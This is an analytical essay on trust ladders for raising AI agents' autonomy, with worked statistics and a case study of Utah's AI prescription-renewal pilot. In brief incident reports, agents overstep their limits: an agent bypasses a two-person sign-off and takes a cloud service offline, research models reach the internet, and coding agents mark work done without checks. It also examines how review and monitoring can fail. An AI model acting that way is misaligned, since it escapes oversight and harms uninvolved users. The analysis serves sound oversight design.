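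Sharkey and colleagues respond to this problem by recommending an audit of every decision that expands a system's affordances. Besides adding new tools, they count giving the system to more users, loosening its guardrails, and letting it train on live data as expansions. They want an audit before each new stage of deployment, and think that changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a user's request) could alter a system enough to warrant another. For the shop, this means a new test when the agent gets release credentials, and possibly another when ten more teams start using it.

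The obvious objection is that this testing takes too much time. If the shop makes 20 such changes a year and each test takes a week, it will spend 20 weeks testing, and its staff will be tempted to call every change minor. Sharkey and colleagues want auditing to be proportional to a system's capabilities and affordances, so adding a search tool might require an hour of testing, while adding release credentials might require a week. But someone has to sort the changes before testing them, which again requires judging what capabilities each change will bring out.

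The rule also works only if someone notices the expansion. In Anthropic's incidents, nobody proposed giving the models internet access, so there was nothing to audit. The shop would need to review requests for more access and also check regularly what its agent can actually reach.

Danger can also increase while affordances stay the same. AISI's agents had the same kind of internet access as earlier models but were more capable. Sharkey and colleagues account for this by calling for more auditing as either affordances or absolute capability grows. Tuan and Sanyal would certify one particular version of an agent, so a new version would need a new certificate. But neither rule clearly covers changes outside the shop. If the payment provider alters its service, last month's test may be out of date even though the agent's version and access haven't changed.

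### Abilities that take months to build

An agent that keeps notes may be better after six months of work than it was when it was tested. The shop could test it for six months, but that would delay any benefit and still wouldn't show how much the agent improves after that.

Testing the agent on six months of old fault reports, in order, with and without its notes, could save time. The agent might get through the reports in a week, giving the manager an early estimate of how fast it learns. This works best for lessons contained in the records, such as which faults tend to return after a holiday sale. The agent can't learn from old reports how customers respond to its own repairs, because it hadn't made any when the reports were written.

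Changes can also accumulate outside the agent's memory. In AISI's incident, one agent left material online that later agents found and used, although AISI had set up the runs as separate attempts. A tester who resets the agent after every run can miss these changes. At the shop, an agent might gradually add small tools to the code that make its later work easier, and a tester using last year's code would be testing the agent without them.

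### Which abilities a copy can measure

Testing in the deployment configuration works for an ability if the copy gives the agent the same feedback as the job, lets testers judge success, and runs long enough for the ability to appear. Repairing code, screening names against a list, and finding flaws in software that testers can install all meet these conditions. For these tasks, the manager can learn what the agent would do unattended without first letting it do so on the live shop. Much of the evidence that autonomy raises capability concerns tools and computing budgets, which a copy can reproduce, so testing in a copy removes a good part of the circularity.

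This kind of testing works much less well for abilities that depend on how other people respond, such as calming an overcharged customer or persuading a colleague to hand over a password. Role-play can show that an agent has some skill at this, but not how well it would do with people who have their own reasons to agree or refuse. Testing can also only roughly forecast the skills an agent develops from the effects of its own work.

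Rare misconduct is difficult to measure even in a perfect copy. If an agent does something harmful on one night in a thousand, a test of 100 nights has about a 90% chance of missing it, but over three years of nightly work it will probably happen at least once. A test in the copy therefore gives the shop stronger grounds for refusing autonomy than for granting it. One theft of false card numbers is enough to justify refusing, but many nights without an incident don't rule out a rare failure, or one that would occur only in the live shop.

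## Raising autonomy in steps

Some evidence about the agent, such as how real customers respond to it, comes only from giving it real autonomy, but the shop can do this a little at a time. A trust ladder turns this into a procedure, with ordered levels of autonomy and rules on the evidence needed to move a system up or down.

Raising autonomy in steps breaks the circle only if the shop lets the agent try each level for a while before deciding whether it stays there. In the invented model, the trust rule never moved the propose-only agent up, and any rule that requires the next level's score before the agent has worked at that level will hold it back in the same way. The agent scores 0.6 after a month in the approval setting and 0.9 after a month of unattended work, and each score is high enough for it to stay at that level.

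Trials also stop the reversals under the danger rule. In the approval setting, the harmful ability scores 0.6, above the limit of 0.5, so the shop returns the agent to propose-only. The agent stays there as long as the manager remembers the trial and doesn't take the restricted agent's harmless behavior as a reason to grant autonomy again.

### What a ladder has to specify

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose four levels of autonomy in *The Agentic Company OS*. In "shadow" the agent drafts actions but doesn't carry them out. In "assist" a person approves each draft. In "autonomous-sampled" the agent acts and a person checks a sample of its actions afterwards, and in "full" it acts freely, subject to later audit. Only a person can raise an agent's level, but a simple program may lower it after a severe failure. Agents can't edit their own levels. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open what evidence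 should justify raising a level, and this is the part of the scheme that the circularity argument calls into question.

They assign trust to each skill instead of to the whole agent. In their example, a sales agent assesses potential customers at the full level but may only draft contract negotiations. The shop has good reason to do the same. Suppose its agent succeeds on 940 of 950 display faults and 30 of 50 payment faults. Its overall success rate is 97%, even though it fails on two in five payment faults.

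One drawback of separate levels is that evidence about payment faults arrives slowly if there are only 50 a year. The skills also share one model and often one set of credentials, so an agent allowed to release display changes could use the same access to replace the payment page. Larsen and Moghaddam therefore put the check in ordinary code outside the model, at the point where an action reaches another system. Their check confirms that the agent is allowed to use the skill, but it doesn't inspect what the action contains.

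The shop could also tie trust to a model version. AISI found that newer models can do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, so a good record under one version doesn't guarantee good work under the next. The shop could move every skill down a level when it updates the model, then restore it after a short check. It would lose some useful work each time, and a shop that updates its model every month may never collect enough evidence to reach the top level.

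### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an exact rule for promoting an agent to greater autonomy. The agent first observes a professional without producing anything. It then drafts in a sandbox where a supervisor reviews everything, next writes drafts that take effect once a person endorses them, and finally works alone while people handle exceptions. A person can authorise the move into the sandbox after a set number of observation sessions. Each later move must satisfy the full rule, separately for each skill.

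The rule divides the agent's outputs into non-overlapping windows of $N$ consecutive outputs. The correction rate $\rho(W)$ is the share of outputs in window $W$ that a person had to correct. Suppose the shop uses windows of 50 repairs, and a programmer corrects 12, 9, 6 and 3 repairs in four successive windows. The correction rates are then 24%, 18%, 12% and 6%.

- **Falling correction rate:** the current rate must be lower than the rate three windows earlier, so $\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3})$. The agent passes because 6% is below 24%.
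- **Low residual rate:** the current rate must not exceed a fixed limit, so $\rho(W_t) \le \tau_{\text{corr}}$. If the shop sets the limit at 8%, the agent passes.
- **Quality score:** if the shop has a validated way of scoring outputs, a set share of the window must reach an acceptable score. If the shop demands that 90% of repairs score at least 0.8, and 46 of the 50 do, the agent passes with 92%.
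- **Human authorisation:** a person must approve the promotion, and the system must record the approval. The agent can't promote itself, however good its figures are.

The first condition makes sense for an apprentice, which ought to improve, but it can hold back an agent that was good from the start. An agent that needs one correction in every window has a steady correction rate of 2%, well under the limit of 8%. The rule never promotes it, because its rate is never lower than it was three windows earlier. An agent that needs no corrections is never promoted either, because its rate can't fall below zero. The shop could waive the condition for any agent whose rate has stayed well under the limit.

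The system lowers a skill's level without a human decision when the correction rate rises above a separate limit, or when requests become too unlike those the agent has handled before. Because the first trigger is a rate, one bad output doesn't cause a demotion. To regain its level, the skill must satisfy the whole promotion rule again, with a new authorisation.

The demotion trigger depends on someone looking for errors. Suppose the unattended agent makes 200 repairs in a month, 10% of them bad, and a programmer checks 20 and finds about two bad ones. Dividing those two by all 200 repairs gives an error rate of 1%, while dividing by the 20 checked gives the true rate of 10%. If the ladder still uses the first calculation after review becomes lighter, it will rarely demote an agent.

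Weber and Taneja tested other parts of their system on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one AI model writing the answers and another scoring them. Giving the agent structured guidance from the professional's material raised the mean score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the requests moved to a new topic, the mean fell to 0.930, and a different way of combining answers brought it back to 0.957. No skill moved up a level in this pilot, so the pilot isn't evidence that the promotion rule selects the right agents. Weber and Taneja call the pilot an illustration and report no confidence intervals.

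### When the reviewer stops checking carefully

A low correction rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness, which researchers on human factors call automation complacency. If the agent's true error rate is $e$ and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of the errors, the recorded correction rate is

$$r = e \times d.$$

Suppose a fifth of the agent's repairs are bad and this never changes. In January the programmer is alert, catches 90% of the bad repairs, and records a correction rate of 18%. By April, after approving hundreds of repairs, the programmer is tired, catches only 30% of the bad ones, and records a rate of 6%. The agent now meets both correction-rate conditions without having improved. The person who authorises the promotion will probably look at the same record and may see nothing wrong. Only the quality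 score could reveal the problem, and only if it doesn't come from the programmer.

Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring how engaged reviewers are and occasionally planting known errors. If the programmer catches 6 of 20 planted faults, the shop can estimate $d$ at 30% and calculate an error rate of $0.06/0.3 = 20\%$. The planted faults have to resemble the agent's own mistakes, because a missing bracket is much easier to spot than a repair that charges the wrong currency once a week. The shop must also make sure nobody releases a planted fault.

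An agent's own record of finished work cannot replace an attentive reviewer. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions with coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit. Of 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark. Unchecked work may still be correct, and 45 sessions are a small sample, but raising an agent's autonomy based on how many items it marks "done" would mean relying partly on its own unchecked claims.

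### A ladder in production

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a ladder that a major cloud provider uses for AI agents that repair network faults. The ladder differs from the Digital Apprentice in what it measures and who makes the decision.

| | Weber and Taneja | Malik |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Observe, sandbox, draft, autonomous | Advise, act after approval, act with later review, act alone on approved kinds of fault, refine its own procedures |
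| Evidence for promotion | Correction rate and, if available, a quality score | Success rate, repair time, unnecessary actions, reversals and human overrides |
| Who promotes | A person, once the figures qualify | An automatic mechanism, once every measure has stayed good enough for a minimum period |
| Demotion | Automatic, for each skill | Automatic, for each kind of fault or for the whole system |
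| Use so far | A small pilot without promotions | Several months in a production network |

Malik reports that agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults without human intervention and take unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, with no effect visible to customers. The system limits how many devices an action can affect and can reverse each action, so a mistaken promotion does less harm than it would in most settings. But Malik doesn't compare error rates just before and just after promotion, so the results show that the arrangement as a whole works on familiar faults, but not how well performance at one level predicted performance at the next.

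Two of the measures also show how review can hold back the ability it is meant to judge. Malik defines success as resolving a fault correctly without human intervention. Under a literal reading, an agent that needs approval for every repair can never succeed, because approval is an intervention. Repair time has a similar problem. If an agent needs three minutes for a repair and then waits 40 minutes for an engineer's approval, its recorded repair time is 43 minutes. If agents had to complete repairs in under 10 minutes before they could work without approval, the wait for approval would keep this agent from qualifying.

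Subtracting the waiting time solves the second problem. The first requires a different measure, such as how often the engineer approves the agent's plan unchanged and the repair then works. But the shop needs a trial at the higher level to see abilities that the agent never gets to use under review, such as noticing at three in the morning that its own repair has caused a new fault.

### What a reversible trial is worth

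Suppose the manager thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent is competent to work unattended. If it is, the shop gains 10 a month, and if it isn't, the shop loses 20. A permanent grant is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$$

a month on average, so the manager should refuse it. Now suppose the shop can run a one-month trial that reveals the truth. It still loses 2 on average in that month. Afterwards it keeps the agent only if it is competent, which is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ a month on average. Over a year, the trial is worth

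$$-2 + 11 \times 6 = 64.$$

The manager's opinion of the agent is the same in both cases, but the trial is worth much more because the shop can end it early, so an incompetent agent costs it one month's loss instead of twelve. A manager who considers only permanent grants will withhold autonomy from many agents that would have used it well.

The calculation changes if the agent can do great damage in a single month. Suppose an incompetent agent would lose the shop 200 in the trial month, perhaps by leaking customers' card numbers. Revoking the agent's credentials at the end of the month wouldn't undo the leak. The trial month is then worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 200 = -74$ and the whole year $-74 + 66 = -8$, so the shop shouldn't run the trial. The trial would break even at a loss of 180.

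A smaller trial can help. If the agent handles only a tenth of the orders, and gains and losses shrink in proportion, the trial month is worth −7.4 and the year 58.6. Handling fewer orders limits losses from wrong charges, which grow with the number of orders. But it doesn't limit the possible damage if the agent can reach the whole customer database while handling one order, so the shop has to restrict the agent's access too.

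Few one-month trials catch every incompetent agent. Let $m$ be the chance that an incompetent agent gets through the trial unnoticed. If it does, the shop keeps it for 11 more months and loses another 220, so the year is worth $64 - 0.4 \times 220m$, or $64 - 88m$. If the trial misses half of the incompetent agents, the year is still worth 20. If it misses more than about 73% of them, the shop would do better to refuse. A fairly crude trial is therefore good enough when losses are small and recoverable.

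Withdrawing autonomy may also cost more than the manager expects. Programmers who used to repair faults at night may have moved to other work, and those who remain may be out of practice. If ending an unsuccessful trial costs 100, the trial's value falls from 64 to 24, and at a cost of 160 it falls to zero. The cost is likely to grow with the length of the trial, because people make more plans around a service the longer it runs. Larsen and Moghaddam want a company to start with one department, keep its old systems in place, and rehearse a return to them before a second department adopts the agent. Without such a rehearsal, the company doesn't know whether it can reverse the trial.

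### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah has been running a trust ladder in public since January 2026. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend parts of the law for companies that want to test AI products. It used this power to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use an AI system to renew prescriptions written by a clinician. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label of their medicine, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health. The system then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 common drugs and may not start new treatments, change doses or handle controlled substances.

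The levels appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
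| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

News reports describe the phases differently. According to Fortune (2026), physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and the company would then sample 10% of cases. The contract counts patients, not renewals, and has no separate count for each category. Its drug list has at least nine classes. If those are Fortune's categories, physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals. Under the contract, with 250 patients and about 190 drugs, they may see some drugs only once or never. Utah's phases apply to the system as a whole, so a good record on blood pressure tablets counts towards autonomy on antidepressants.

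The contract specifies what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the conditions for moving to the next phase more fully. Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins, and in both phases before phase three. Without a pass mark, officials can decide what counts as safe after they have seen the results.

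A later Utah pilot closes this gap. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines, must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

#### A request to stop

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study was done before the system was granted autonomy, and it tested a different task, since a doctor treating a new complaint looks for different things than one renewing an old prescription. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a medical journal article from March, criticised the limited evidence before deployment and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation.

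On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician may adjust a dose, notice a new interaction or find that the drug has stopped working. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

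The state refused the next day. It pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was already working to the normal standard of care. This is a fair answer about phase one, but the board was worried about what would happen without a physician. The safety of phase one can't show whether the system would be safe then, because the physician is part of what makes phase one safe.

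#### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the main figures from the first results, which the state published in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of its clinical escalations and considered the other 31% too cautious.

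The 97% is less informative than it looks. A second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but the published figures don't include a second review of renewals that the first physician accepted. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system didn't ask about a new heart drug, the physician might see no reason to object. The 9% of cases where physicians wanted more information may therefore be the most useful part of the record. Even 97%, the more generous figure, would fall short of Legion's first pass mark, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

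The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The State of Utah has since started an independent evaluation. It also told the board, in slides, that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds up, 91% may be close to the highest agreement anyone could expect, and a pass mark of 98% would require more agreement than physicians reach with each other.

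Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because of the overcautious cases. This would reduce needless refusals but would also change the system being tested. If the 31% applies to all the cases it declined, about 9% of all cases were overcautious refusals. Approving just those as well would raise approvals from 72% to about 81% of cases, and roughly one approval in nine would be of a kind the system had never made before. The agreement rate from the first five months wouldn't cover these new approvals. After such a change, the fair course is to restart the count for phase one, at least for the newly approved kinds of case.

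#### Benefits that appear only higher up

The circularity also appears in the pilot's evidence on usefulness. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. When the system and physicians disagreed, the risk was minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary patients. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of it were due in later phases.

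That order protects patients, but it means phase one can't show the main benefit Doctronic promises, which is saving physicians' time. The system saves much less time while a physician reviews every renewal. Whoever approves phase two will have to rely on evidence of safety and a forecast of benefit.

#### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

The system had not moved up a level by October, nine months after the launch. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a physician still had to approve every recommendation. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list. The state had also formed a working group with the licensing board.

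The newer pilots have stricter terms. Nolla Health's system may write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and weekly, after the fact, for the next 400, then checks at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. That approval is the human authorisation in Weber and Taneja's rule, and it prevents a company's system from gaining autonomy automatically at the 251st patient.

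Commercial pressure mostly favors moving a system up the ladder, since a company earns little from one that needs a physician for every decision. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs, including some injections, and has talked to regulators in Arizona. Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns that one approved use of AI in health care tends to lead quickly to a much larger presence than anyone first envisioned. The people who design ladders can add to the pressure. Larsen and Moghaddam measure success mainly by how long an agent takes to reach full autonomy, although they check this against failures and reversals.

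Utah has not yet given in to the pressure. The system stayed on its first level for at least nine months, and its list of drugs got shorter. But Utah's pilot has had an active licensing board and national press coverage. A shop that promotes its own agent has neither, so it has a greater need for a pass mark fixed in advance and a reviewer who gains nothing from the promotion.

The pilot may also become harder to reverse as it grows. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". The state can cancel the agreement in a day, but patients who rely on the service would then need appointments in a state where most counties are short of primary care physicians.

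### Staged reviews for whole models

Developers can also use a ladder for a new model before anyone outside the company has access to it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described moving a model from research to internal use and then to release, with a review before each step. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

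Each step here extends trust to a whole model rather than to one skill, and gives the model more users and more kinds of work. Even the lowest level carries risk. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A quick stop limits the damage from a mistaken promotion if someone notices the problem in time to give the order.

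Staff use tests a model on real tasks with real consequences, but employees of an AI company are unusual users. They are likely to be better than most people at instructing a model and catching its mistakes, so it may look more useful during staff use than it will after release. They also have little reason to try to use it to harm anyone, so months of trouble-free staff use reveal little about what a criminal could do with it.

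## How far evidence from one level supports the next

A trust ladder promotes a system based on its record at the level below, so the circularity argument applies at every step. The manager of the shop knows how the agent did while a programmer approved its changes, and must decide whether to let it make changes at night without approval. A trial at the new level would supply direct evidence, but someone has to authorise the trial first, and an agent can do lasting damage in its first week. How well the old record supports the decision depends on how long the record is and how much changes when the autonomy is granted.

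### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the agent has taken 1,000 steps in the approval setting and none has caused a failure. The rule of three is a quick way to interpret such a record. If nothing has failed in $N$ independent trials, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is at most about $3/N$, which here is 0.3%. The exact bound is the rate $\varepsilon$ that solves

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N = 0.05,$$

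because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all $N$ trials.

The 0.3% bound applies to a single step, and a repair takes 20 steps. If steps fail independently, an unattended repair could fail with a probability of $1 - 0.997^{20}$, or about 6%. Counting repairs gives the same figure, since 1,000 steps make only 50 repairs and $3/50$ is 6%. To bound the failure rate per repair at 0.3%, the shop would need 1,000 clean repairs, or 20,000 steps.

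*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies this reasoning to a program that checks each action an agent is about to take. The program counts clean approvals separately for each kind of action on each resource. A common rule lets an agent stop asking after ten clean approvals, but ten don't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. An operator who tolerates 5% needs 59 in a row, and one who tolerates 2% needs 149. For 13 of the paper's 33 kinds of action, no number is enough, because they can't be undone however good the agent's record is. Deploying software is one of the 13, so under this policy the shop's agent would never release its own changes unattended.

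A rule that promotes an agent after 59 clean steps in a row becomes unreliable when a shop applies it for a long time, because the agent can start a new count after every rejection. An agent that fails on 5% of steps will reach 59 in a row after 392 steps on average, and one that fails on 10% will get there after about 5,000. The 95% confidence applies only to a run of 59 steps chosen in advance. A shop that waits for the first clean run of that length will eventually promote almost any agent.

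### The reviewer's share of the record

As Taneja and Weber point out, a person let through every approved step, so even a longer record bounds only the failure rate under review, while the operator needs to know the rate without review.

Suppose the agent gets 3% of its steps wrong and the programmer catches 95% of those errors. About 0.15% of the approved steps fail, and the agent has roughly a one-in-five chance of completing 1,000 approved steps without a failure. Working alone, it would get through a 20-step repair without an error only 54% of the time. Taneja and Weber know of no way to close this gap from the approval record alone.

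Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. During road tests, a safety driver watches the car and takes over when something goes wrong, and the number of takeovers per mile tends to fall as the technology matures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that this number doesn't measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. They are also likely to trust the car more and pay less attention as it improves, so takeovers may fall faster than the danger does.

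The shop can learn more from its record if it logs the reason for each correction. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether a car's planned movement is safe. Some logs record that the software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. The paper shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. "Corrected by programmer" is just as vague, since the programmer may have renamed a variable or prevented a double charge. The shop could run the rejected changes on a test machine to see what they would have done.

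Reviewers sometimes approve an agent's actions as a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the agent then already has more autonomy than the company's policy states. The paper recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A record of approvals given as a formality is more relevant to unattended work than a record from a careful reviewer, but only if someone later checked whether the approved actions had worked.

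### Confidence in the next stretch of work

For systems that must fail very rarely, the rule of three requires impractically long records. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would need 275 million fatality-free miles (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average driver. Strong evidence from before the road test can reduce the number. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles would be enough if assessors were already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers. If they were only 10% confident of that, the same cautious method would require 476 million.

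Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose that the operator make a limited claim about the next stretch of operation, such as 95% confidence that there will be no mishap, rather than prove a failure rate for all time. If that stretch passes without a mishap, it supports a claim about a longer one. They call this "confidence bootstrapping", and the "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation that the record supports at the chosen confidence.

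The calculation starts with a probability $P$ that the system has no fault of the relevant kind and so will never cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, each use fails with some unknown probability $q$. After $T$ uses without a mishap, the probability of at least one in the next $kT$ uses is

$$\frac{(1-P)(x - x^{k+1})}{P + (1-P)x}, \qquad x = (1-q)^T,$$

where $x$ is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first $T$ uses. Nobody knows $q$, so Bishop and colleagues assume the value that makes the result as bad as possible. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown itself already, and one that almost never does will probably stay hidden in the next stretch too. The worst case lies between them.

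With $P = 0.92$ and $k = 5$, the worst case is just under 5%, so a clean record supports 95% confidence in a further stretch five times as long. On these assumptions, a fixed fleet of test cars that has run for two months without a mishap can run for the other ten months of a one-year pilot. If the fleet keeps growing, the record supports a shorter period, because more cars cover the supported mileage sooner. With new cars arriving at a constant rate, one clean year supports about another year and a half instead of five.

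The table gives the prior confidence that different horizons require.

| Next stretch, as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A clean record adds most when the next stretch is short. An operator who is 50% sure that the system is free of faults can still be 95% confident that it will get through a stretch one fifth as long as the last without a failure. For a stretch a hundred times as long, nearly all the confidence has to come from what the operator believed before the record began. The remaining risk applies to each stretch, so it adds up over many.

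Aircraft certification seems to work similarly. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out that a new type may make about a thousand test flights, while all aircraft of that type may eventually make a hundred million or more. The tests can't support confidence in all those flights, but together with the other safety evidence they can support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six with a larger fleet.

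The difficult input for the shop is $P$, because nobody could seriously be 92% sure that a language model has no fault that would ever cause a wrong charge. Bishop and colleagues accept that such confidence is rarely plausible for complex machine-learning systems, and offer a version that starts from a very low failure rate instead of zero. The original version suits a simple safety device, such as a program that brakes when a fixed obstacle gets too close. The shop might have that much confidence in a short program that blocks every change to the payment page.

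Doubt about the starting claim matters most in the early days. In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, the example is a system whose assessors are 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, it might fail once in a thousand. The upper bound on the risk of the next use is then

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5},$$

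or one in 100,000. Almost all of this comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so proving an even lower failure rate with the same 99% confidence would hardly help.

Bootstrapping also assumes that the failure probability stays the same, which is certain only if neither the system nor its use changes. If the shop lets an unattended agent handle 20% of orders instead of 10%, with the same access and the same kinds of order, the old record counts in full as evidence. But removing the programmer changes the conditions that produced the record.

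### Carrying evidence into a new context

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study how much an old record is worth after the operating context changes. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in one city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Let $X_A$ be its probability of failure per driving scenario in the first period and $X_B$ the probability in the second. The assessor holds the no-worse assumption, $X_B \le X_A$, with a confidence of 0.9, because hazardous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving, compared with 14% of winter driving.

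The assessor also starts 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter ones, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds very little.

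The paper covers the same vehicle in different seasons and leaves changes to the system itself for future work, so applying it to autonomy grants is an extension. $X_A$ would be the agent's failure probability per step when a programmer approves its changes, and $X_B$ its failure probability per step without that approval. If all the other numbers carried over, 1,000 approved steps would count for as much as about 120 unattended ones. The confidence of 0.9 is the number least likely to carry over.

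Zhao and colleagues show how much depends on whether evidence from one level supports the next. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers there, and the company wants to show the same in a second city.

| Confidence that the second city is no worse | New fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
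| 80% | About 170 million |

With 20% doubt, the second city needs more miles than the first did, even though the company now has more evidence. This is because the assessors had direct reasons to trust the car in the first city, but have only the comparison to rely on in the second.

The old record also has a ceiling. Let $\theta$ be the assessors' initial confidence that the car meets its safety target in the first city, and $\varphi$ their confidence in the no-worse assumption. It follows from the formula of Zhao and colleagues that, without any driving in the second city, the guaranteed confidence can't exceed

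$$1 - \frac{1-\varphi}{\theta}.$$

With $\theta = 0.9$ and $\varphi = 0.8$, the ceiling is 78%. If the assessors thought the second city was as likely as not to be worse, the ceiling would be 44%, however many miles the car had driven in the first city.

### Why a grant puts the assumption in doubt

Unlike a car that goes from winter to an easier season, an agent that loses its reviewer moves to harder conditions. Nobody corrects its mistakes any more, so its failure rate may well rise. It can also do things it couldn't do before, and its earlier record contains no trials of those.

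Failures can become more harmful with greater autonomy even if they don't become more frequent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into 12 types of breakdown between people and AI agents. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy, but they differed in how far the harm spread, whether anyone could undo it, and what the user could do about it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist in 2023, he could close the window. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, asked to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent. Incident databases contain only failures that someone reported, so these cases don't show how often agents fail at each level.

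The no-worse assumption, as both papers define it, covers only the probability of failure. Suppose the agent fails on 0.3% of steps both before and after the grant, so the assumption holds exactly. If a failure costs the shop 10 under review and 2,000 when it reaches a night's customers, the expected loss over 1,000 steps rises from 30 to 6,000. A manager would need to be confident that failures will be neither more frequent nor more expensive, and the best evidence for both would come from unattended work.

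Granting autonomy in steps avoids the circularity at some steps but not at others. When a step only gives the agent more orders of the same kind, the assumption that it will do no worse than before is nearly certain, so its record at the previous level supports the step. Removing the reviewer or granting new credentials can make that assumption less likely than not. The earlier record then justifies a small trial but gives little reason to expect the trial to succeed.

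### When small steps are enough

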